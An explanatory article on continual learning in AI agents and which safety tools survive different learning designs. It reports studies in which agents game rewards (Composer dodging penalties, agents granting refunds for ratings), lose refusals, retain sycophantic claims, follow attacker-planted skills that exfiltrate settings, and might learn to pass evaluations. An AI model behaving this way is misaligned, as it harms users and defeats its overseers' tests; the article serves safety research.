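# Which safety preparations for continually learning AI agents hold up whatever the design

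## What is continual learning, and how might language model agents come to do it?

Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that comes from the system's own experience, without a separate round of retraining and release. People learn this way constantly. A new employee who hears once that the warehouse closes early on Fridays will plan around it from then on. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not learn this way, and neither do most of the agents that companies build on them. A language model agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run commands or send messages and then react to the results. Several research groups and companies are trying different ways to add continual learning, and it is unclear which will prevail or whether agents will use a mixture. This matters for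 safety because a developer's pre-release tests assess the system only as it was when the tests were run.

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that determine its output for a given input. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, which freezes the model, and tests what it can do, what it refuses to do and how it behaves when testers try to provoke it. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment, and the release snapshot is the version that went through the full set of tests. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling the model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights. Part of the reason for freezing is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new tends to overwrite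 what it knew before, suddenly and badly. Another reason is that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback.

An agent can also hold information outside its weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has just opened. A session is a stretch of work that shares one context window, and each exchange within it is a turn. External memory consists of files, notes, skills or databases that the agent writes and later reads while its weights stay fixed. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is reading from external memory. Transformer likens Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

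### One correction at four levels

Researchers used to study continual learning mainly as a problem of changing weights without forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) traces a shift towards adaptation of the whole system, with memory and skill libraries counted alongside the model's parameters. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give the wider view a compact form. They describe a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ by its state $z_{s,t}$, which covers everything that experience can change and that shapes later behaviour: weights, memory and context. At each turn the system receives an input $x_{s,t}$, produces an output $y_{s,t}$ and gets some feedback $r_{s,t}$ from its surroundings. Writing $U$ for the update mechanism,

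$$z_{s,t} = U(z_{s,t-1},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t}),$$

and the system draws its answer to any new input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. The same question can therefore get different answers in March and in June, or from two copies of the same product with different histories.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a date format. The assistant edits a file that the project's build script generates from a template, and the next build overwrites the fix. The programmer tells the assistant to leave generated files alone and change the template. What happens to that correction depends on the level at which the system learns.

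A frozen system's state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every session $s$ and turn $t$. The assistant treats each request as if it were the first, and it is just as likely to make the same mistake the next time it is asked to fix a date.

In-context learning, which Pacchiardi and colleagues label CL1, keeps the correction in the context window. The assistant can use it while editing templates for the rest of the afternoon, but a new session the next morning starts from $z_{0,0}$, without the correction. Whether this counts as "lasting" depends on how long sessions run. It hardly does in an hour's chat, but the case is stronger for an agent that works for weeks in one session.

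In storage-based learning (CL2), the assistant saves what it learns outside the model, and its weights remain those of the release snapshot. For example, it adds a line to a notes file saying that the files in this folder come from templates, and it reads that line in later sessions. The note has no effect unless it is in the context window, so the assistant has to find it at the right moment and then act on it.

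With parameter-based learning (CL3), training on the correction updates the model's weights, the numbers inside it. In later sessions the assistant has nothing to look up, but it is slightly more inclined to edit the template. Nobody can open a file to see what it learned. It may have learned to edit the template or to avoid editing when unsure, and a test on this one folder would not distinguish between these lessons.

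Real systems can combine these levels. They can also learn separately for each user or pool what they learn into one central model. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning that a user starts and new versions that a provider releases, because in neither case does the system adapt continuously and on its own.

The state itself is a poor thing to measure because it is enormous, differs in kind from system to system, and mostly has no bearing on general behaviour (a customer's billing record, for example). Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore add a behavioural profile $b_{s,t}$, a much smaller description of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses or how honest it is). Drift is the accumulated difference between $b_{s,t}$ and the profile $b_0$ of the release snapshot. Copies of one product drift apart because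 they encounter different users and tasks, and because each copy's outputs influence what it encounters next. For example, a programmer who has seen the assistant mangle templates will stop asking it to edit them. This feedback is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study whole trajectories of behaviour and not only the starting point.

### What makes the learning hard to oversee

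How worried to be depends on more than the level. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on continual learning in language model agents, draws three further distinctions, all matters of degree.

Updates are bounded if something limits how far the system can move from its release snapshot, and unbounded if nothing does. A notes file limited to twenty lines is fairly tightly bounded, but a model that takes a training step every night with nothing pulling it back is unbounded, even if each step is small. Bounds matter because they determine how long the original test results stay informative.

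Updates are legible if people can read and understand them, and opaque if they cannot. The line about templates is legible. Memory updates are usually legible and weight updates usually opaque, but there are exceptions. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, keeps the core model frozen and runs a small neural memory module beside it, which changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Even though the main model is frozen, an overseer has no notes to read. According to the post on safety and alignment, researchers may also find ways to interpret some weight updates.

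Learning can also stay with an individual copy or reach many copies at once. If the programmer's assistant keeps private notes, a bad lesson spoils one person's work. If it writes to a memory that all the company's agents read, or if its experience feeds a single central model, the lesson spreads to other copies. The post describes opaque memories shared across many instances as a further risk and expresses hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the general public.

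### What exists in late 2026

Storage-based learning is already common. Chat products keep memories across sessions, and coding agents read instruction files and "skills", which are folders of written procedures that an agent can load when a task requires them. Most of this material is text that people can read. It is less clear how much an agent can gain from it without any change to its weights. A company that sells agent memory has tried to measure this.

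In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models a shared store of natural-language rules and ran them on 97 simulated banking conversations, four times each. The agents could already search about 700 policy documents, so any gain had to come from the memory. After each conversation the agent wrote down a lesson, in most cases a single rule of the form "when this, then that". In one condition it knew only whether it had succeeded. In another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large, a model with public weights, succeeded in 6.4% of trials without memory, 10.3% with memory and success-or-failure feedback alone, and 17.0% with memory and corrections. For Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, memory with corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better than its own baseline when it read the store the other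 had built.

So experience can improve a frozen model, at least on problems that recur. Here they recurred exactly. Each agent attempted the same tasks four times, and in the corrections condition it received the answer after a failure. The paper argues that the store does more than cache answers, because a rule helps only if the agent recognises the situation in a fresh conversation, and because the rules transfer between models. But the transfer test used the same 97 tasks, and an answer in plain English would transfer too. The first round gives better evidence of whether lessons carry over to new tasks. Agents reached the later tasks in that round with a store full of lessons from earlier ones, yet first-round success was no better than with no memory. The paper attributes this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means the experiment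 didn't measure whether lessons from some tasks can help with others. Each condition was also run only once, with perfectly reliable feedback, and the product's own developers ran the test.

Retention was also imperfect. When it received corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next trial only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone. A correct note in the store evidently does not guarantee correct behaviour.

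The nearest thing to continual learning through weight updates in a mass-market product comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. (The post was published on 26 March 2026, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*.) RL, or reinforcement learning, is a form of training that strengthens whatever earns a higher reward score. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from people's interactions with the current version. It turns their reactions into reward scores and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole loop takes about five hours. In a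 controlled comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits survived in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's loop doesn't fit neatly under any definition of continual learning. Each version is frozen while it serves users and goes through tests and a release, so on a strict reading this is just a very fast version of the ordinary cycle. In practice, a system that changes several times a day in response to its users raises most of the same questions as continual learning. The updates are opaque, and everyone who uses the new version shares them. Jackson and colleagues also describe how a reward can train unwanted behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to avoid a penalty on risky edits by asking a clarifying question. Editing rates began to fall steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring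 and changed the reward.

Other firms are selling the same idea as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it works and have the platform retrain it automatically. Its listed customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to train models in contract analysis. The founders say people stay in control of the training.

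None of this amounts to a frontier model whose weights change as people use it. As far as public reporting up to late November 2026 shows, no developer has released one, though a company could be running one internally. *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, in Search Engine Journal, describes a "sleep" method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented on 27 October. While taking input, the model holds new information in fast short-term components. It then stops taking input, moves that information into dormant parameters that it unlocks, and trains on examples it generates. On a series of translation tasks in unfamiliar languages, a model using this method kept almost all of what it had learned from earlier tasks, while standard fine-tuning caused forgetting. If that result held at scale, it would remove one of the main reasons developers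 freeze weights.

In a November experiment, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The experiment demonstrates a possible update mechanism, but it is still some way from an agent that learns on the job.

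### When does the learning have to go into the weights?

If notes could do everything that weight updates can, developers would have little reason to accept opaque changes to the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight update methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of the methods change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook. Four retrain all the weights, and the other two, which the paper classes as context compression, make smaller or temporary changes. No method did best in every case, and which methods did better depended on how the world changed between stages.

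The model moved through three unrelated subjects, first tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, a weight-based method that trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

The results were different when the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and retain those that had stayed the same. GEPA picked up the changes best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). SDFT did worse. Its pull towards earlier answers had helped across subjects but interfered here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was the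 only full retraining method to take in new facts without losing old ones.

Updating the weights looks most useful when the signal is faint and spread over many examples. Harrington and colleagues trained the model on company filings from 2015 to 2020, year by year, to predict whether the share price would rise over the following 30 days. Both text methods got worse at predicting later years, as did GRPO, whose rewards were too noisy to learn from. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, although very few future years were left to test on by the end of the series. GEPA's rewritten instructions had filled up with generic advice about financial analysis, perhaps because thousands of weak hints can't be summarized in a page of instructions.

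Written playbooks and fine-tuning both helped agents complete chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, where each step built on what the agent had already done. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised the 8B model's from zero to 40.0%. The 8B model was trained on a stronger agent's successful runs, which accounts for part of its gain, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

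Harrington and colleagues conclude that text-based methods alone are not enough in most of the settings they tested. That seems right for the two methods they tried, but both carry forward a single body of text, in which a new lesson can displace an old one. They did not test a searchable store like the one Tablan and colleagues used, where adding a rule about biology need not affect a rule about finance. Harrington and colleagues also warn that larger models, or models that reason before answering, may behave differently. If their results hold, developers have a reason to keep recent facts and procedures in text and to train slow, diffuse skills into the weights, and an agent built that way would learn through both text and weights at once.

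## What goes wrong when an agent keeps learning after its safety tests?

Whether an agent learns through text or through weights, it does so after its developer has finished making it safe. At present, safety training comes roughly last. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then trains it to be capable and useful, and then trains it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. The developer then tests and freezes the model, so no later training can undo the safety training. Safety researchers call this the last-mover advantage. Safety training loses this advantage if the agent learns on the job, because its users and working environment keep changing it afterward.

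Further learning can weaken an agent's safety training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the weights behind safe behaviour are not kept separate from those behind other skills, so an update that teaches an assistant a new programming library could also weaken its refusals. The abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes that many alignment techniques assume a single static model, as pre-release tests do. An agent that learns only through external memory keeps its safety training intact, but before it acts it reads text that testers never saw. Testers could write sample memories, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

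Continual learning also weakens the protection that developers get from filtering pretraining data. They can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, so that the model never learns it. A frozen model with a search tool may still find that material, but it can use only what fits in one session and retains none of it. A learning agent could study it for weeks and remember it. An agent can also pick up dangerous skills without anyone intending harm. The Oxford Martin piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant that becomes better at exploiting software flaws because it works with legitimate security researchers.

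A developer could filter what the agent learns from after release, but an attacker could supply harmful material in small, harmless-looking pieces. Catching this is harder than checking a customer's fine-tuning data, which a company can scan as a whole before training starts. Filtering the pretraining data would still help shape the model's early inclinations, and if the agent stores its lessons as text, software can inspect them. These points are inferred from how the systems work, and they don't show how quickly a real agent would learn what the pretraining filters removed.

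### How behaviour can change

The simplest way for an agent to go wrong is for its job to reward bad conduct. Developers can remove tasks that teach bad habits from ordinary training, but an agent that learns at work learns from whatever succeeds. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical assistant that loses its refusals this way. Users object when it refuses, and many have good reasons. If it learns from user satisfaction, it learns that objections are usually legitimate and refuses less often. Milder problems have already occurred. Cursor's Composer learned to dodge a penalty by asking questions, and OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

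An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and an agent that can do this may eventually ask the same about its instructions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Someone who moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism has done something like this. The result could be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or horrifying. A learning agent can also save its conclusions and build on them. Researchers disagree about whether agents will question their highest-level goals at all, and none of the experiments described below tests this.

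Companies have a reason to let copies of an agent share what they learn, since having a thousand copies learn the same lesson separately would be wasteful. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread between copies, because it gives an agent a motive to shape what later copies value. Traits can also pass between models through data that appears unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Legible memory can make it easier for an agent to reproduce itself. If everything it has learned is in text files, it can copy those files without having to steal any weights.

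People can also corrupt an agent on purpose. Someone who tricks a frozen model has to trick it again in the next session, but a learning agent may retain the effects of one successful attack and cause harm after the attacker has left.

### When the weights change

The evidence about weights comes almost entirely from laboratory training runs, not from agents that learned while serving users. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Jan Betley and colleagues later found that models they had fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Both results come from one-off fine-tuning on data the researchers chose. They show that a narrow lesson can have broad effects, but they only suggest what continual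 learning would do, because they don't measure how often an agent would learn such lessons from everyday work.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) came closer to continual learning in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they tested models that had trained on tasks the models had generated themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe after training on self-generated data, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. They also retrained two models with 7 billion weights each for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

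Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer and builds its own training tasks around its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

These runs do not closely match a deployed product. Some of the Absolute Zero models were "base" models, which have not been trained to be assistants, so they had less safety training to lose than a product such as Claude. The runs also included no user feedback, which could have made the results better or worse.

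Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the self-trained models with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### When only the memory changes

Freezing the weights does not prevent these problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents first carried out harmless web and household tasks and saved what they learned. They then received harmful requests, with relevant memories added to their instructions. On all three benchmarks, all seven models carried out more harmful requests with the memories than without them.

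Longer instructions can affect a model regardless of their content, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
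| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore accounts for most of the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to agents writing down mostly how to get tasks done and hardly ever when to stop. Giving an agent more memories at once made it less safe. But some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In the household test, memories sometimes corrected the format of an agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. This explained 38.9% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from safe to unsafe.

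Deployed agents will also receive harmful requests and refuse some of them. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of such refusals, harmful behaviour rose much less. But the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks, apparently because they refused too readily.

Shao and colleagues found an even larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing software and summarising what had worked. With those summaries in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

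They also tested whether memory could lead agents to seek good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history that linked a questionable shortcut to past success. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, no model did so. In one medical case, Gemini advised a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers designed the histories to provoke this behavior, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in normal use.

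In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved consistently until, some time between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The test was small, with only ten questions at each check, but it suggests that an agent could pass one scheduled test and change sharply before the next.

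Memory can also preserve a user's mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, outlasts a conversation. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user expresses a doubtful view over five turns. The agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat, using only the notes it chose to write. In one example, a user insists that it is never right to throw things away and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving", which the agent records as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for clients, without mentioning the method, the agent tells the clients to catalogue everything they own.

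Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, agents relied on a user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs when they had saved it, compared with 35.6% when they hadn't. The saved notes often made this worse by recording an opinion as a fact or a rule. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4%, compared with 17.8% for claims the agent hadn't saved.

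The note may not be responsible for the whole difference. An agent that readily accepts a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap only slightly, to 28.4 points, but the agents still chose what to save. Mao and colleagues also firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. In one framework, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that fewer notes explain only about two points of the six-point drop in the failure rate. The instruction may also have made the model more sceptical in general.

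Newer models did much better on this test. In one framework, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 15.2%. But the latest models from four developers still failed more often after saving a mistaken claim (40.8% of runs) than when they had not saved it (16.8%).

These cases fit a general lesson from *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026). Information can be legitimate where an agent first encounters it but become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority. For example, it is useful to know that a customer hates throwing things away, but that is a poor basis for advising other people.

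### When the agent saves skills and tools

A saved skill tells the agent how to act, so a harmful one can do more direct damage than a mistaken note. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can get an agent to save a harmful procedure and follow it later. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude Code to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings out.

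Each of the 25 test episodes contained nine tasks from an attacker and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 saved unsafe skills, which can do damage only if the agent retrieves and follows them. In the new session, 19 combinations retrieved unsafe skills and 15 caused harm.

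On average, agents caused harm in 13.1% of the tasks in the new session. When the researchers replaced the attacker's tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so the experiment is mainly evidence about deliberate manipulation.

The 1.5% figure is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because Mao and colleagues gave their experienced agents harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues gave theirs harmful ones. Together, the results suggest that ordinary work makes an agent more willing to go along with a harmful request but seldom leads it to cause harm when nobody asks it to.

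An attacker may need fewer than nine malicious tasks. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the rate of harm in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average in the other test, so the rise over the first three tasks is probably more informative than the exact rates.

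A company that looked only at the agent's usefulness could easily miss the problem. Learning skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on the attacker's tasks in 17.

Agents that write their own software tools can also save dangerous mistakes without an attacker's help. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent might write a tool to unpack compressed files in the first task, then use it in the second on a file crafted to write data where it shouldn't. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of those cases the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment didn't include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reusing tools.

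The agents were also bad at noticing malicious code hidden in tools from the internet. The best of six models rejected only 7.28% of 371 such samples. When the researchers told it to check for safety, it rejected 69.0%.

Even a change in how an agent organises its work can make it less safe. Shao and colleagues used an automated search to improve a coding agent's workflow, which ended up generating three answers and combining them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step in this harmless-looking workflow tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

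*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of agents that reuse their own changes across generations, reports that unsafe actions can continue after someone detects such a failure.

### Can experience make an agent safer?

Agents sometimes become safer with experience. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents were least safe at the start of a session. Their benchmark, SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), gives an agent up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, before one of 400 harmful requests. All seven models tested, whose weights are public, were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely 5.7% of the time at first and 57.8% after 20 tasks. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model from the start, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

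The effect also appeared on Agent-SafetyBench, where ordinary tasks improved safety by about 8 points on average. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of ordinary tasks made agents less safe on this and other benchmarks, but they used only the web-related part of Agent-SafetyBench and mostly different models.

SODA measures changes within a single session, so it isn't evidence about lasting learning. But agents in both experiments read about earlier harmless work before receiving a harmful request, so their opposite results are puzzling.

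What the agents read may be part of the explanation. In SODA, they see users' earlier requests in the session and their own replies. Sun and colleagues found that the requests mattered more. With the real requests and replies, Llama 3.3 70B acted safely 62% of the time after 20 tasks. When they replaced the replies with stock phrases such as "Sure, I can help", the rate rose to 86%. When they kept the replies and replaced the requests with random text, the rate was 26%, barely above where the model started. The other models showed smaller or less consistent differences.

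Sun and colleagues suggest that a series of ordinary requests gradually puts the model into the role of a careful agent. The memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were mostly lessons about how to complete tasks, which may encourage an agent to complete the next one too. Giving the same models both kinds of text would test these explanations directly. Until someone runs that test, developers cannot assume that experience will shift an agent's safety in a particular direction, and a safety score from a fresh session could be too low or too high.

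## How can one tell whether a preparation will survive a change of design?

A developer who wants to keep checking an agent after release may have to choose safety tools before anyone knows how the agent will learn. Some tools would still work if the agent stored what it learned in its weights instead of in notes, but others would become nearly useless. A safety measure is a robust preparation if it keeps most of its value under every plausible design, and a design-specific preparation if it has much value under one design and little under others. A developer can tell which kind a tool is by listing what it needs from the system and checking which designs supply it.

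### What preparations need from the system

Most preparations rely on some of the same five conditions: that developers can save the agent's state, tell one update from the next, read what changed, reverse the change, and question the agent while its learning is switched off. The table gives a rough judgement of how well three designs meet these conditions, though a particular version of any design could do better or worse.

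| Condition | Text notes | Weight updates in batches | Weights that change constantly for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the state | Yes | Yes | At great cost |
| Tell one update from the next | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the change | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reverse the change | Yes, often one note at a time | Yes, by restoring an older copy | Only from a saved copy |
| Question the agent with learning off | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer builds a switch |

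Saving an agent's state means saving every part that changes as it learns. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) describes a system that trains its planning model's weights on the results of its plans while storing some of those plans in an external memory. A developer who restored last week's memory but kept this week's weights would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

When an agent learns in separate updates, such as saving a note or completing a nightly training run, testers can compare it before and after each one. This can also be possible when an agent learns in both ways. The system in *Macaron-V1* (2026) first tries changes to its prompts, skills and use of tools. Each set of changes is a configuration that developers can run and compare with others. The system then trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on the most useful of the valid attempts. The accepted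 configuration stays separate, with its own version history, so developers could test the system before and after the training.

Some memories, like the one in Google's Titans design, aren't stored as readable text. *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compresses long records of an agent's past work into learned prompt tokens, which are numbers that the model takes in alongside ordinary text. These tokens save space in the context window, but people can't read them as text.

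Reversing a change is easiest when the agent stores each lesson separately, for example in its own document, because someone can then delete a lesson that causes harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Developers can restore an older copy of the weights, but they then lose everything useful the model has learned since.

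If testers can't switch off an agent's learning, the agent also learns from every test. The Oxford Martin piece warns that a model under continuous evaluation might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. This is fairly easy to avoid with agents that use external memory. *Decision Context* (2026) tested such an agent on 71 scenarios and gave it a fresh memory store for each one, so nothing carried over between scenarios.

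A regression suite is a fixed set of behavioural tests that developers rerun after a change. It works only if the agent learns in separate updates and developers can test it without teaching it anything. Agents that learn through text notes or batched weight updates can meet both conditions, so the suite would survive a switch between those two designs.

A memory reader, a program that inspects what an agent has written, works only if the agent's changes are stored in a readable form. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a similar program for skill files. The program converts the text before and after an edit into lists of numbers, and uses the difference to estimate whether the edit makes an agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. It got the direction right for 91.2% of 68 labelled edits, which is encouraging, though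 the test covered only one trait and a small sample. If the agent learned through its weights instead, the program would have no text to compare.

A weight-comparison tool checks two saved copies of a model for worrying differences. It fails for an agent that learns only through notes, because the agent's weights are the same before and after it learns.

Some preparations survive a change of design only in part. A provenance log can record when an update happened and which experience caused it, as long as updates are separate events. To record what the agent learned, the change must also be readable, so those entries would be mostly blank if the agent started storing what it learns in weights instead of notes.

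A requirement is easy to overlook when every current system meets it. Many alignment techniques, for example, assume a single static model, and nobody had much reason to write that assumption down while all deployed models were frozen.

### A design that breaks almost everything

If each user has a separate copy of the model, and each copy adjusts its weights after every message, there is no longer an obvious time to run the regression suite. The Oxford Martin piece finds no natural boundary, whether at a million interactions or ten million, where a model becomes a new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that developers should ideally test a learning system after every change, but that this is infeasible when the system changes often and differently for each user.

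Even saving the state becomes hard. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a full copy for each of a million users would take 54 petabytes. Adapters would reduce this a great deal, since the developer would save only the small part that differs between users. But if the system can't pause its learning, the tests will still change the agent.

Preparations that need only the agent's outputs still work after a change of design. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect output filters to stay useful for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but to miss harms from newly learned abilities and tendencies, or catch them too late.

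A developer could restore some of the missing conditions, for example by collecting each day's lessons and applying them overnight. So "robust" always means robust across some list of designs. A regression suite is robust if the list contains only text notes and batched weight updates, but hardly any preparation is robust if the list also contains a learner that never pauses.

### Choosing one tool

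A tool that works under every design can still be the wrong one to build, because a specialised tool might do far more good under the design it suits. Suppose a team can build only one tool and doesn't know whether agents will learn through text memory or through weights. The invented numbers below represent how much harm each tool would prevent, on an arbitrary scale.

| Tool | Value if agents learn through memory | Value if agents learn through weights | Greatest regret |
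|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regression suite | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Memory reader | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Weight-comparison tool | 1 | 9 | 8 |

If one tool were best in both columns, the team could choose it without estimating any probabilities. The statistician L. J. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman considering a property before a presidential election should buy it now if he would buy it whichever party won. The principle doesn't help here, because the suite is only second best in each column. Its robustness favours it, but the team still has to decide how much weight to give that.

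One way is to compare expected values. The expected value of a tool is the average of its payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. If $p$ is the probability that agents learn through weight updates, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E(\text{suite}) &= 6,\\
E(\text{memory reader}) &= 9(1-p) + 1p = 9 - 8p,\\
E(\text{weight comparison}) &= 1(1-p) + 9p = 1 + 8p.
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory reader is worth more than the suite when $p$ is below 0.375, and the weight-comparison tool is worth more when $p$ is above 0.625. In between, the suite is best. A team that put $p$ at 0.5 would expect 6 from the suite and 5 from either specialised tool. A team that put it at 0.2 would expect 7.4 from the memory reader and should build that. So the team needs only a rough estimate of $p$, but researchers disagree even about that.

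Savage also proposed a rule, minimax regret, that doesn't use probabilities. He defined regret as the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. If agents learn through weights, a team that built the memory reader gets 1 when it could have had 9, so its regret is 8. A team that built the suite has a regret of 3 under either design. The rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is the suite.

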